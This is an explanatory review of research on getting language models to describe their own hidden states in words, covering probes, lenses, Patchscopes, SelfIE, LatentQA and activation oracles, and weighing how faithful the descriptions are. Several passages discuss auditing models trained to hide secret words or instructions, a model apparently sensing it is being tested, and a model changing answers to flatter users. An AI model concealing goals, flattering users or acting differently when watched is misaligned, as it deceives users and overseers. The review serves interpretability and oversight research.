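# Whether language models' natural-language self-reports match what their hidden states encode

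## What is a hidden state, and what would a faithful description of one be?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what comes next. At each stage of processing, it computes a long list of numbers for every small piece of the text. Researchers call each list a hidden state or an activation. The lists hold the intermediate results of the computation, and nobody can tell what those results are just by looking at the numbers.

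Since about 2024, researchers have been developing ways to get a language model to describe a hidden state in plain English. Accurate descriptions would let any reader learn about a model's internal processing, including processing that leaves no trace in the output. But wrong descriptions are also fluent and specific, so they mislead readers. Researchers disagree about how well the descriptions match the hidden states, including about what would count as a match.

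### From a sentence to lists of numbers

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each of the eight words here is probably one token. The model then looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer.

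*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 48 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 1,600 numbers. An eight-token sentence therefore produces 384 hidden states, or about 614,000 numbers, in a model that is tiny by current standards.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, divide the work of a layer into two steps. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take something from the vector at "Dallas". A step called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each vector by itself, and facts learned in training often enter here. The model adds both results to what was already there:

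h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) stands for the hidden state after layer ℓ. Since each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The vector for the last token, "is", starts out holding hardly anything beyond which token it belongs to, according to Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At the final layer, multiplying the vector in the same position by a fixed table of numbers, called the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and so yields the next word, ideally "Austin". Between these two points, the vector has to pick up that the sentence is about a capital and involves Dallas, and the model has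 to get from Dallas to Texas. The text never mentions Texas, so if the model represents it at all, it does so in the hidden states.

Usually, none of the 1,600 numbers stands for Texas on its own. A single number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many numbers. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, models represent more concepts in a vector than it has numbers, so the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Whether or not it is correct, researchers need a tool to read a hidden state.

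### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states. To test for information about Texas, a researcher would collect hidden states from many sentences, label each by whether the U.S. state in question is Texas, and fit weights so that a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, information about Texas can be recovered from the hidden states.

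One reason to be careful with this result is that the probe may have learned the task itself. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so researchers also train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. They also favor simple probes. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the common view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a complex one may infer features the model does not use.

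A hidden state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues set up synthetic tasks that a model could solve without using a certain property of the input. Probes still extracted that property with high accuracy. So an accurate probe shows that a hidden state encodes a property, but not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no training or labels. GPT-2's intermediate guesses are mostly wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the lens shows "enormous" and "massive". In very early layers it often shows nonsense.

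The logit lens depends on the layers sharing roughly one coordinate system, and in some models they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer and works at much earlier layers. But each correction is fitted to match the model's final output, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, the readout may show the result of the computation and hide the intermediate steps.

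Even when a lens works, it misses some information. When a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the word appears in the logit lens only in the very last layers, though the model must have kept it somewhere before then. A newer variant by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a hidden state makes more likely at any later point, on average over a thousand prompts. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, this lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The same work found that most of the features in the model's hidden states lie outside the part that this lens identifies as ready to be put into words, so a complete description in English may be hard to get.

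Both tools are also limited in what they can express. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) criticize probes for covering only categories someone chose in advance, and lenses for returning only a ranked list of tokens. Neither tool produces a sentence, so neither can show how concepts are related. For example, "Texas" and "capital" may both appear in the output without any sign that the input sentence is about the capital of Texas.

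### Encoded and used

Researchers test whether a model uses information in a hidden state by changing the hidden state and watching the output. One method subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along a probe's direction. If the output gets worse, the information was contributing to it. If the output doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may carry the same information in a second form.

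Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas sentence this way on Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as its benchmark. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". As Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, the features belong to a second, more transparent network built to imitate the original, so the label "Texas" depends partly on how good the imitation is. But the changed answer came from the original model, so the intermediate step very likely had something to do with Texas.

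Most cases are less clear. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded very strongly when one particular name was the answer. Suppressing them weakened the model's preference for that name, so they did contribute. But the model still got 98% of the test prompts right with fifteen such features suppressed at once. A model can use a feature to varying degrees, and a feature that responds strongly may have little effect on the output.

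### Faithful to what?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations of a model's decision from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In the paper's example, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that has nothing to do with how the program arrived at the prediction.

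Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. A description of a hidden state is likewise faithful to the extent that its claims are true of that state, and it can easily contain four true claims and one false one.

But true of the hidden state in what sense? Call the model under study the subject model, the text it was processing the source prompt, and the model that produces the description the verbalizer. Suppose the verbalizer receives a middle-layer hidden state from the word "is" in the Dallas sentence, and its description includes "a question about Texas". One can check this against four different things:

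- The input text. It mentions Dallas and an unnamed state, and never Texas.
- The information recoverable from the hidden state. The claim is true if, say, a well-controlled probe can find Texas there.
- The information the model uses. The California swap is good evidence that Texas passes this test in Claude Haiku 3.5.
- The model's wider knowledge. The model has learned that Dallas is in Texas, and that would be so even if this hidden state carried nothing beyond "Dallas".

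Now suppose the description had been "a question about the city where President Kennedy was shot". The model has surely learned this fact too, but the text does not mention it and answering the question does not require it. A verbalizer that got only "Dallas" from the hidden state could add Kennedy from memory. The description would then be correct about Dallas but would misdescribe the hidden state, unless the hidden state happened to carry that association. The error is worse when the learned fact contradicts the text, as when a description calls a broccoli green although the source prompt called it purple.

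*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for instance by prompting the model. Texas hardly qualifies, since anyone with the source prompt and a basic knowledge of geography can supply it. The description may therefore be accurate and still be no evidence that the verbalizer found Texas in the hidden state.

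Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about which country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalizer's answer might come from what the subject model has encoded about Alice. Or the verbalizer might recover only the input text from the hidden state and then answer using information about Alice in its own weights. If the verbalizer is a copy of the subject model, both routes will tend to produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one it used.

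### The missing answer key

Nobody can read hidden states, so nobody can check a description of one the way a bilingual reader checks a translation from French. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who understood a model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people rate plausibility instead.

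Grading a description against the facts does not show whether it is faithful to the hidden state. Suppose a weak model wrongly places Dallas in Oklahoma. A faithful description of its hidden state would mention Oklahoma, and a grader checking for factual accuracy would mark that description wrong.

The gap affects training and terminology as well as testing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can train a verbalizer on correct answers only where they have some way to know what the hidden states encode, which keeps the training data narrow. The blog post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) scores claims as "plausible" if they are true of the text, and avoids "true" because that might suggest accuracy about the underlying computation.

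So every test relies on a substitute for the key, and the substitutes check different things. Comparing a description with the source prompt checks it against the text. Rebuilding the hidden state from the description checks whether the words contain enough information to identify it, which Šekrst and Geld argue differs from describing it correctly. In concept injection, researchers add a known concept to the hidden states, so they can be sure of one fact about them, but the situation is artificial. Interventions like the California swap check what the model uses.

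Researchers disagree about how much an indirect check can establish. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states sometimes included the claim that the model believed it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the claim appeared. It appeared more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. They concluded that the method can detect unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state encoding only that the prompt looks artificial, or has the format of a benchmark, would produce the same pattern. They seem to be right, so the experiment is decent evidence that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but much weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

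Researchers have tried to get three kinds of self-report from models under these conditions. They can insert a hidden state into a new prompt and let a model with no special training, often the subject model itself, continue the text. They can train a verbalizer to describe hidden states, usually starting from a copy of the subject model. Or they can ask the model about itself in an ordinary conversation, in which case they don't give it a hidden state to describe, and it may answer without drawing on the relevant ones.

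## How is a hidden state turned into words?

A language model turns vectors into text whenever it responds to a prompt. Researchers use this ability to get a description of a hidden state, which they insert into a prompt where a word's vector would normally be.

### Patchscopes, step by step

Ghandeharioun and colleagues named the general procedure Patchscopes. It has four steps:

1. Run the subject model on the source prompt and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
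2. If necessary, transform the saved vector. This matters mainly when the verbalizer is a different model, because the same direction may mean something else there.
3. Run the verbalizer on a reading prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x", and pause at a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the saved vector, then let the verbalizer finish its computation and generate text.

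The replacement in step 4 can be written as

h*(j, m) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h(i, ℓ) is the subject model's hidden state for token i after layer ℓ, f is the transformation from step 2, and h*(j, m) is the verbalizer's hidden state for the placeholder, which is token j of the reading prompt, after layer m. When a model reads its own hidden states, f usually leaves the vector unchanged.

One of the experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Suppose the source prompt is an encyclopedia sentence about the United States entering a war. The researcher saves the hidden state of "States", the last token of the country's name, after layer 10. The researcher then runs the reading prompt "The largest city in x" and, after layer 5, say, replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one. GPT-J then continues a sentence about the largest city in whatever the vector represents. The trial counts as a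 success if "New York City" appears within 20 tokens.

The wording of the reading prompt determines what kind of description the model produces. "Tell me facts about x" prompts the model for general information. A list of words, each repeated after an arrow, that ends in a placeholder gets the model to name a single token. The logit lens is a case of the same scheme in which the vector goes straight into the last layer without further processing.

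To get longer descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a reading prompt that gives three names, each with a one-sentence description, followed by the placeholder. They used it to read the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna 13B, one layer at a time. The first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. Layer 4 gave a title held by queens, and layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. At layer 6 the model described Diana herself, including her years of birth and death and her humanitarian work. The descriptions suggest that the vector at "Wales" takes in more of the preceding words as it moves up through the layers.

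### What comes from the vector and what doesn't

The reading prompt contains none of the source prompt's text, so if a description is specific to the source prompt, the information must have come from the inserted vector, unless the verbalizer guessed correctly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that moving the vector to a new prompt also stops it from picking up more information from its old context.

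But the layers after the insertion can add learned facts, as in the Kennedy example. They almost certainly did in the GPT-J experiment, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-J answered correctly when asked normally. A vector that contained only "United States" would have been enough to produce "New York City". The same applies to Diana's dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that their method shows what one can get out of a vector with the help of the remaining layers, but does not guarantee that the vector stored all of it.

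This matters for the scores that made Patchscopes popular. It did significantly better than a linear probe on six of twelve sets of factual and commonsense questions, and about as well on five others. Its average accuracy at naming a company's CEO was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe. Its average accuracy at naming the outside color of a fruit was 71.0%, compared with 35.5% for the probe.

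I'd expect a gap like this even if both tools found the same information in the vector, partly because six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. A probe also can't name a CEO who was missing from its training data, whereas GPT-J can. The scoring also favored Patchscopes, which was marked correct if the right answer appeared for any choice of insertion layer, so it had up to 28 attempts where the probe had one. Still, the results show that the vector usually identifies the company or the fruit well enough for the model to produce the right answer.

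### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a very similar method at about the same time. The main difference is their reading prompt, which is a chat message made of placeholders, followed by the beginning of the model's reply: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The model completes the reply by summarizing a message that is really a hidden state. The prompt needs no examples and doesn't name an attribute such as a color or a capital.

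SelfIE also specifies some choices that Patchscopes leaves open. The verbalizer is always the subject model, which in most of the experiments was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Chen and colleagues repeated the placeholder five times, filled every copy with the same hidden state, and inserted it at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They reasoned that because each layer adds to a running total, vectors from different layers should encode information in roughly the same way. This was a hypothesis, and the failure of the logit lens on the early layers of GPT-Neo is a reason to doubt that it holds for every model.

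Inserting the vector early does limit the placeholder's influence on the description. When a researcher overwrites the placeholder at layer 10, the vectors at that position in the first nine layers still represent the letter "x", and the model can use them when generating each new word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected that this made some of their descriptions worse. Those descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), which adds small trained adapters to SelfIE, avoids the problem by inserting the vector before the first layer, so that no layer processes the original placeholder.

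A second problem is that language models tend to keep going. If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the hidden state may have contained only Mount Everest, and the rest may be the model continuing its own sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

score = P(word | earlier words, hidden state inserted) − P(word | earlier words, nothing inserted)

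A word's score is high if inserting the hidden state made the word more likely. If "tourist" is about as likely to follow "Mount Everest is a popular" with the hidden state as without it, its score is near zero, and the word is not good evidence of what the hidden state encodes.

This is a useful filter, but it doesn't show where a word came from. The hidden state may well contain a fact that the earlier words also make predictable, and that fact would get a low score. When a fact gets a high score, the vector may contain the fact itself or only identify a topic from which the later layers retrieve it.

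Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE's accuracy on descriptions of simple text-game worlds. Given the hidden state from the last mention of an object, SelfIE had to choose between two possible states of that object, such as open and closed. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which was about as good as a probe trained on 100 examples. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence of faithfulness, but guessing would be right about half the time, so the lower end of that range is only modestly better than chance.

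### LatentQA: training on questions and answers

Patchscopes and SelfIE both take a vector from the middle of a model's own computation and put it in a place meant for a word, which is a kind of input the model was not trained on. Barez and colleagues describe training the verbalizer as a way to deal with this mismatch.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's hidden states. Each of the dataset's 16,732 items starts with an instruction to the original model, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a user's message and sometimes the model's reply. The researchers save hidden states from this text at layer 15 and insert them into the copy at layer 0, the first layer, together with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?". They then adjust the copy's weights to make the correct answer more likely.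 They compare this to how developers teach language models to answer questions about images.

A verbalizer could get good at this task just by repeating the words of the instruction. To make that harder, Pan and colleagues sometimes withhold the instruction's hidden states and supply only those of the later text. The instruction affects these later states through attention, so a verbalizer may still be able to infer from them that the model is playing a pirate.

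A verbalizer trained to answer questions about hidden states did better than Patchscopes, SelfIE and probes on the tasks tested in 2024. But training introduced a new problem, because the data can teach a verbalizer to guess. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the instruction in each prompt, without looking at any hidden states. If the instruction describes a pirate, for example, the training rewards the verbalizer for naming the pirate's favorite food even if the hidden state of a later word doesn't encode it.

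### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept the question-and-answer format and trained on far more, and more varied, data. Their verbalizer, called an activation oracle, is usually a copy of the subject model with an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapter. The reading prompt contains, in order, the layer the hidden states came from, one placeholder for each hidden state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".

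The training set has about a million examples of three types:

- Predicting context (600,000 examples). From the hidden states of a stretch of web text or chat, the oracle has to produce the words that came just before it or just after it. This needs no labels, so any text will do.
- Classification (336,000). The oracle answers yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets, for instance about whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence is in.
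- Questions about instructions (64,000). These come from LatentQA.

The oracle also receives hidden states in a different way. Patchscopes overwrites the placeholder's vector, but an activation oracle adds to it, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own hidden state at the placeholder, v is the hidden state to be described, and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as h. Karvonen and colleagues chose this method because when they overwrote the hidden state at the same layer instead, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training. The formula discards the length of v, so the oracle's descriptions can't reflect anything encoded only in that length.

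They tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, in which someone has trained a model to have a secret or an odd behavior and an investigator has to find out what it is. In one task, versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such tool 52%. On a task with models trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, the oracle tied with an existing tool at 2 out of 5, the score for roughly identifying the subject. On three of the four tasks, the oracle matched or beat every other method, including methods that only involve prompting the model.

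These were good results for a verbalizer whose training included no hidden states from models with secrets. They also suggested that varied training data helps. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. The training method also seems easy to reproduce. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used it to train an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B. On three types of yes-or-no question absent from its training data, that oracle scored 92.5%, 85.3% and 84.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

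Still, at 21%, the oracle named the wrong word, or no word, about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues list this as a limitation. Oracles aren't trained to express doubt, so they often answer even when they have little evidence.

### Trouble with realistic tasks

Models with planted secrets are artificial. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests whether the published oracles help with more ordinary questions about safety. It mostly studies Qwen3-32B as it works through problems in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer.

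About half of the oracle's answers (49.4% of 77) were too generic to be useful. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any math problem. The more specific answers were often wrong. While the model was arranging plates around a table, the oracle reported that it was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". While the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. A counting problem might suggest those subjects, but such descriptions are not much help to a reader.

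Correct answers were also hard to interpret. An oracle is trained mostly to reconstruct nearby text, so it can recover the words around a hidden state and base its answer on those. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. If the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, a reader could have learned as much from the text. The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding facts about politically sensitive events in China, an oracle given no hidden states did at least as well as one given them.

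They therefore designed three tests in which the nearby text doesn't give the answer away:

- Predicting a number. The model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out its reasoning. The oracle kept predicting "10" or "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8369.
- Spotting flattery. The model had changed its answer to agree with the user, and its reasoning did not mention the user's preference. The oracle's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A probe got 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training data, which flatters it.
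- Noticing missing information. The model worked on a logic or math problem that was either complete or lacked a necessary fact. The researchers then forced it to write exactly the same words in both cases and gave the oracle the hidden states of those words. The oracle's verdict on whether something was missing was the same in 53 of 54 cases.

I think the third test is the most telling, because the words are identical and only their context differs. It doesn't show whether the oracle missed a difference in the hidden states or those few hidden states hardly differed, but the outcome is the same for someone who wants to use the oracle.

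The oracle did better on tasks closer to its training. When choosing among four possible reasons why a model was about to change course, it was right 66% of the time on 15 questions, against 47% for a language model that saw only the text. Jakkli and colleagues considered their results significant evidence against the current oracles, but expected better training to fix much of the problem. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without hidden states and tasks that control for text inversion.

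### The wording of the question

Oracles sometimes fail because of how the question is worded. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The model nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo then gave an oracle hidden states from the place where the model writes its recommendation, so the answer should have been easy to read. With the same hidden states each time, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

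Sixteen cases is a small sample, but a difference this large is a problem for anyone who treats an oracle's "no" or "unclear" as evidence that a hidden state lacks some information. Jo suggests first testing each wording on hidden states where the answer is known.

When a question names two options, the oracle will pick one even if the hidden state has nothing to do with either. In a control using hidden states from text about philosophy or recipes, Jo's oracle chose "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. Without this control, nobody could have known that "drive" is a nearly uninformative answer from this oracle, while "walk" is fairly informative.

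*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found a similar effect on a much larger scale, with 6,000 trials for each of four oracles. It used the secret-word task with twenty possible words. When answering in free text, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named the right word 41% of the time. When the researchers instead computed how likely the oracle was to produce each of the twenty words and took the most likely one as its answer, accuracy rose to 65%. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, accuracy rose from 22% to 59%.

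| Oracle for | Free text | Choice of twenty words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

In most of its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the twenty words. It wrote things like "secret" or "password", often repeating a word from the question. So an oracle can extract information from a hidden state and still fail to put it into its answer. An investigator who can list the possible answers may still be able to recover that information, but people who look for hidden goals usually can't list them.

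Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't help, since the one for Gemma-2-9B gave 100% almost every time. It works better to ask the same question twenty times with some randomness and measure how often the answers agree. The choice of layer also affects accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues got 6% accuracy from hidden states halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and 41% from those three quarters of the way through.

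### A better recipe

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the vagueness and the false claims. Their co-authors included Karvonen, who had worked on the original oracles, and Nanda, who had worked on the criticism. The team suspected that the LatentQA questions partly caused these problems, since hidden states often don't contain the answers, and made four changes.

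The most important of these was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought from the subject model in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. This is meant to make both guessing and text inversion less effective. The questions still depend on Sonnet's assessment of what the hidden states are likely to contain, because a thought that the subject model writes down later may not have been present in the earlier hidden states.

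The second change replaced the web text in the context-prediction task with text written by the subject model. The third gave the oracle hidden states from five neighboring layers, a little past the middle of the model, instead of from one layer. The fourth doubled the strength of the added vector.

AObench, a collection of tests built to measure the effect, includes several of the tasks from the criticism. Its scores are adjusted so that guessing gets zero. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and the new context-prediction text alone raised it to 0.274.

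The oracle's answers also became more specific, rising from 0.076 to 0.205 on a scale adjusted the same way. At first it did worse at avoiding false claims, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to more specific answers containing more claims that can be false. Over the later steps, its score for avoiding them rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in usability substantial. The new oracle still makes things up frequently, and they recommend asking repeatedly here too. On the secret-word task, at least eight of ten attempts agreed in 19.4% of cases, and the agreed answer was correct in 94.3% of those.

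Bauer and colleagues also defend the original oracles against part of the criticism. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's answers were right exactly half the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. They conclude that Jakkli and colleagues' poor result was largely an artifact of this tendency. That result was also an AUC, so the explanation works only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated it from the oracle's written answers and not from the underlying scores.

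The number of hidden states also matters. Asked to explain why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given the hidden state of one token and 2.10 when given those of fifty. With about twenty, it matched a text-only baseline, in which Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text.

That comparison favors the oracle, but others were less encouraging. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for narrow tasks could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. Early in the project, they trained a model on the same examples with the preceding text in place of the hidden states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this experiment only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held across all tasks, they write, an oracle could still show whether a particular hidden state contains some piece of information,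 but it would be no more useful for monitoring a model than reading the text.

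## Why does a model say "green" when its context said purple?

Activation oracles sometimes answer from general knowledge instead of reading the hidden state. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang et al., 2026) studied this problem in Patchscopes, using cases where general knowledge gives the wrong answer. In one example, a model reads "Here is a purple broccoli." When the researchers insert the hidden state at "broccoli" into a question about color, the model answers "green".

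The researchers conclude that the hidden state at "broccoli" encodes "purple" and that the model's learned association between broccoli and green overrides it. The wrong answers are common, but this explanation is less certain. "Purple" may never have affected that hidden state, or the researchers may have inserted the state at a layer where it could no longer change the answer.

### The experiment

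Gong and colleagues started with 1,202 names of everyday objects from LVIS, a dataset for image recognition. They counted how often each name appeared with each color in part of RedPajama, an open imitation of the text used to train Meta's Llama models. They took the most frequent color as the noun's usual color and used the second most frequent in the source prompt. Removing 56 entries that have no color, such as "Internet", left 1,146 nouns.

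Next, they checked which of these associations each model had learned. They asked "The color of a broccoli is green or purple?" and then asked again with the colors swapped, because language models tend to favor whichever option comes first. If a model chose the usual color both times, the noun went into that model's biased set. All other nouns went into its non-biased set.

In the main test, the source prompt was "Here is a purple broccoli." and the reading prompt was "The color of x is green or purple?" The researchers replaced the hidden state at "x" with the one at "broccoli". If a noun had several tokens, they repeated the "x" to match. They again used both color orders and averaged the results.

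Their measure, the Show Rate, is the share of answers that give the color from the source prompt:

SR = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[M(Tᵢ) = aᵢ]

where D is the set of test items, M(Tᵢ) is the model's answer to the reading prompt for item i, and aᵢ is the color in the source prompt. The bracket counts as 1 if the two match and as 0 otherwise.

The biased sets also covered three other kinds of association, with nouns from an existing dataset by Hernandez and colleagues. For culture, one source prompt was "Here is a Jewish Ajahn" (an Ajahn is a Buddhist teacher), and the question was whether the religion was Buddhism or Judaism. For age, the model read about "an exceptional young mentor" and had to choose between old and young. For gender, it had to choose between "he" and "she", for instance after reading about a compassionate man. The Show Rates on the biased sets, without any correction, were:

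| Model | Nouns in biased color set | Color | Gender | Culture | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 166 | 37.05% | 24.06% | 36.84% | 50.00% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 344 | 39.10% | 3.33% | 35.87% | 50.00% |
| Llama3-8b | 483 | 23.40% | 0.00% | 9.68% | 67.24% |
| Qwen3-4b | 516 | 48.20% | 34.78% | 45.69% | 56.67% |

Only the color task has a non-biased set for comparison. Gong and colleagues report that the Show Rate was 11.84% to 28.47% lower on biased nouns, depending on the model, and 18.84% lower on average. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but percentage points seem more likely, because they also call the improvement of up to 33% from their correction method, BALOR, "relative" even though the matching rise in their results, from 23.40% to 56.42%, is 33 percentage points.

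The models did even worse when the reading prompt didn't list the two colors. Instead, the prompt gave a few other nouns with their less common colors and ended with "the color of x is". The Show Rate for color fell to between 5.42% and 18.41%, partly because the models could now name any color, and every answer except the one in the source prompt counted as wrong.

### What the scores can show

A model that always picks the first option gets a Show Rate of exactly 50%, because the color from the source prompt comes first in half of the questions. Two of the four models scored exactly 50.00% on the age task, as they would if they ignored the hidden state and chose by position. Qwen3-4b's 48.20% on color is also close to 50%.

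An average near or below 50% can arise in different ways. Llama2-7b's 37% on color could mean that it answered "purple" in both orders for 37% of the nouns and in neither order for the rest. It could also mean that it chose by position for 74% of the nouns and gave the usual color for the other 26%. The hidden state often conveyed the color in the first case but never did in the second. Gong and colleagues report only the average, so either is possible.

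Llama3-8b's 23.40% is more informative because a score that low means the model failed to name the source prompt's color in both orders for at least 53% of the nouns. If it mostly named one of the two options, it chose the object's usual color far more often than position alone would produce. The inserted vector therefore probably identified the object, since the model could hardly prefer green for an unknown "x".

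The comparison between biased and non-biased nouns is hard to interpret because a large gap in accuracy could appear even if there were no "purple" for the learned association to override. Suppose the hidden states contained the nouns but no information about color, and the model answered exactly as it did when the researchers sorted the nouns. It would score 0% on the biased set, because it chose the usual color both times for every noun in that set. It would score at least 50% on the non-biased set, because for each of those nouns it either chose by position or chose the less common color both times. The gap would therefore be at least 50 points.

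The actual gap was much smaller, and the scores on biased nouns were well above zero. The inserted vector may have conveyed the color for some of the nouns. It may also have identified the noun less clearly than the written word did, so that the model relied more on position.

Scores on the non-biased nouns also seem to have been low. The four color scores in the table average about 37%. If the settings were the same in both experiments, the average on non-biased nouns was about 56% if the drop of 18.84 is in percentage points, or about 46% if it is a relative change. Either way, the models did little better on these nouns than if they had always picked the first option.

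A wrong answer is unfaithful only if the hidden state at that noun encoded the color, and Gong and colleagues did not test this for each noun. To choose a layer for patching, they added a question such as "What color is broccoli?" to the source prompt and used the logit lens to compare the two colors' scores at each layer, averaged over the whole dataset. An average can't show which nouns' hidden states encoded the color, and the added question could make the model retrieve a color that it would not retrieve from the original source prompt. They also trained a probe to recognize colors from the hidden states at nouns, but used it only to find a direction for each color.

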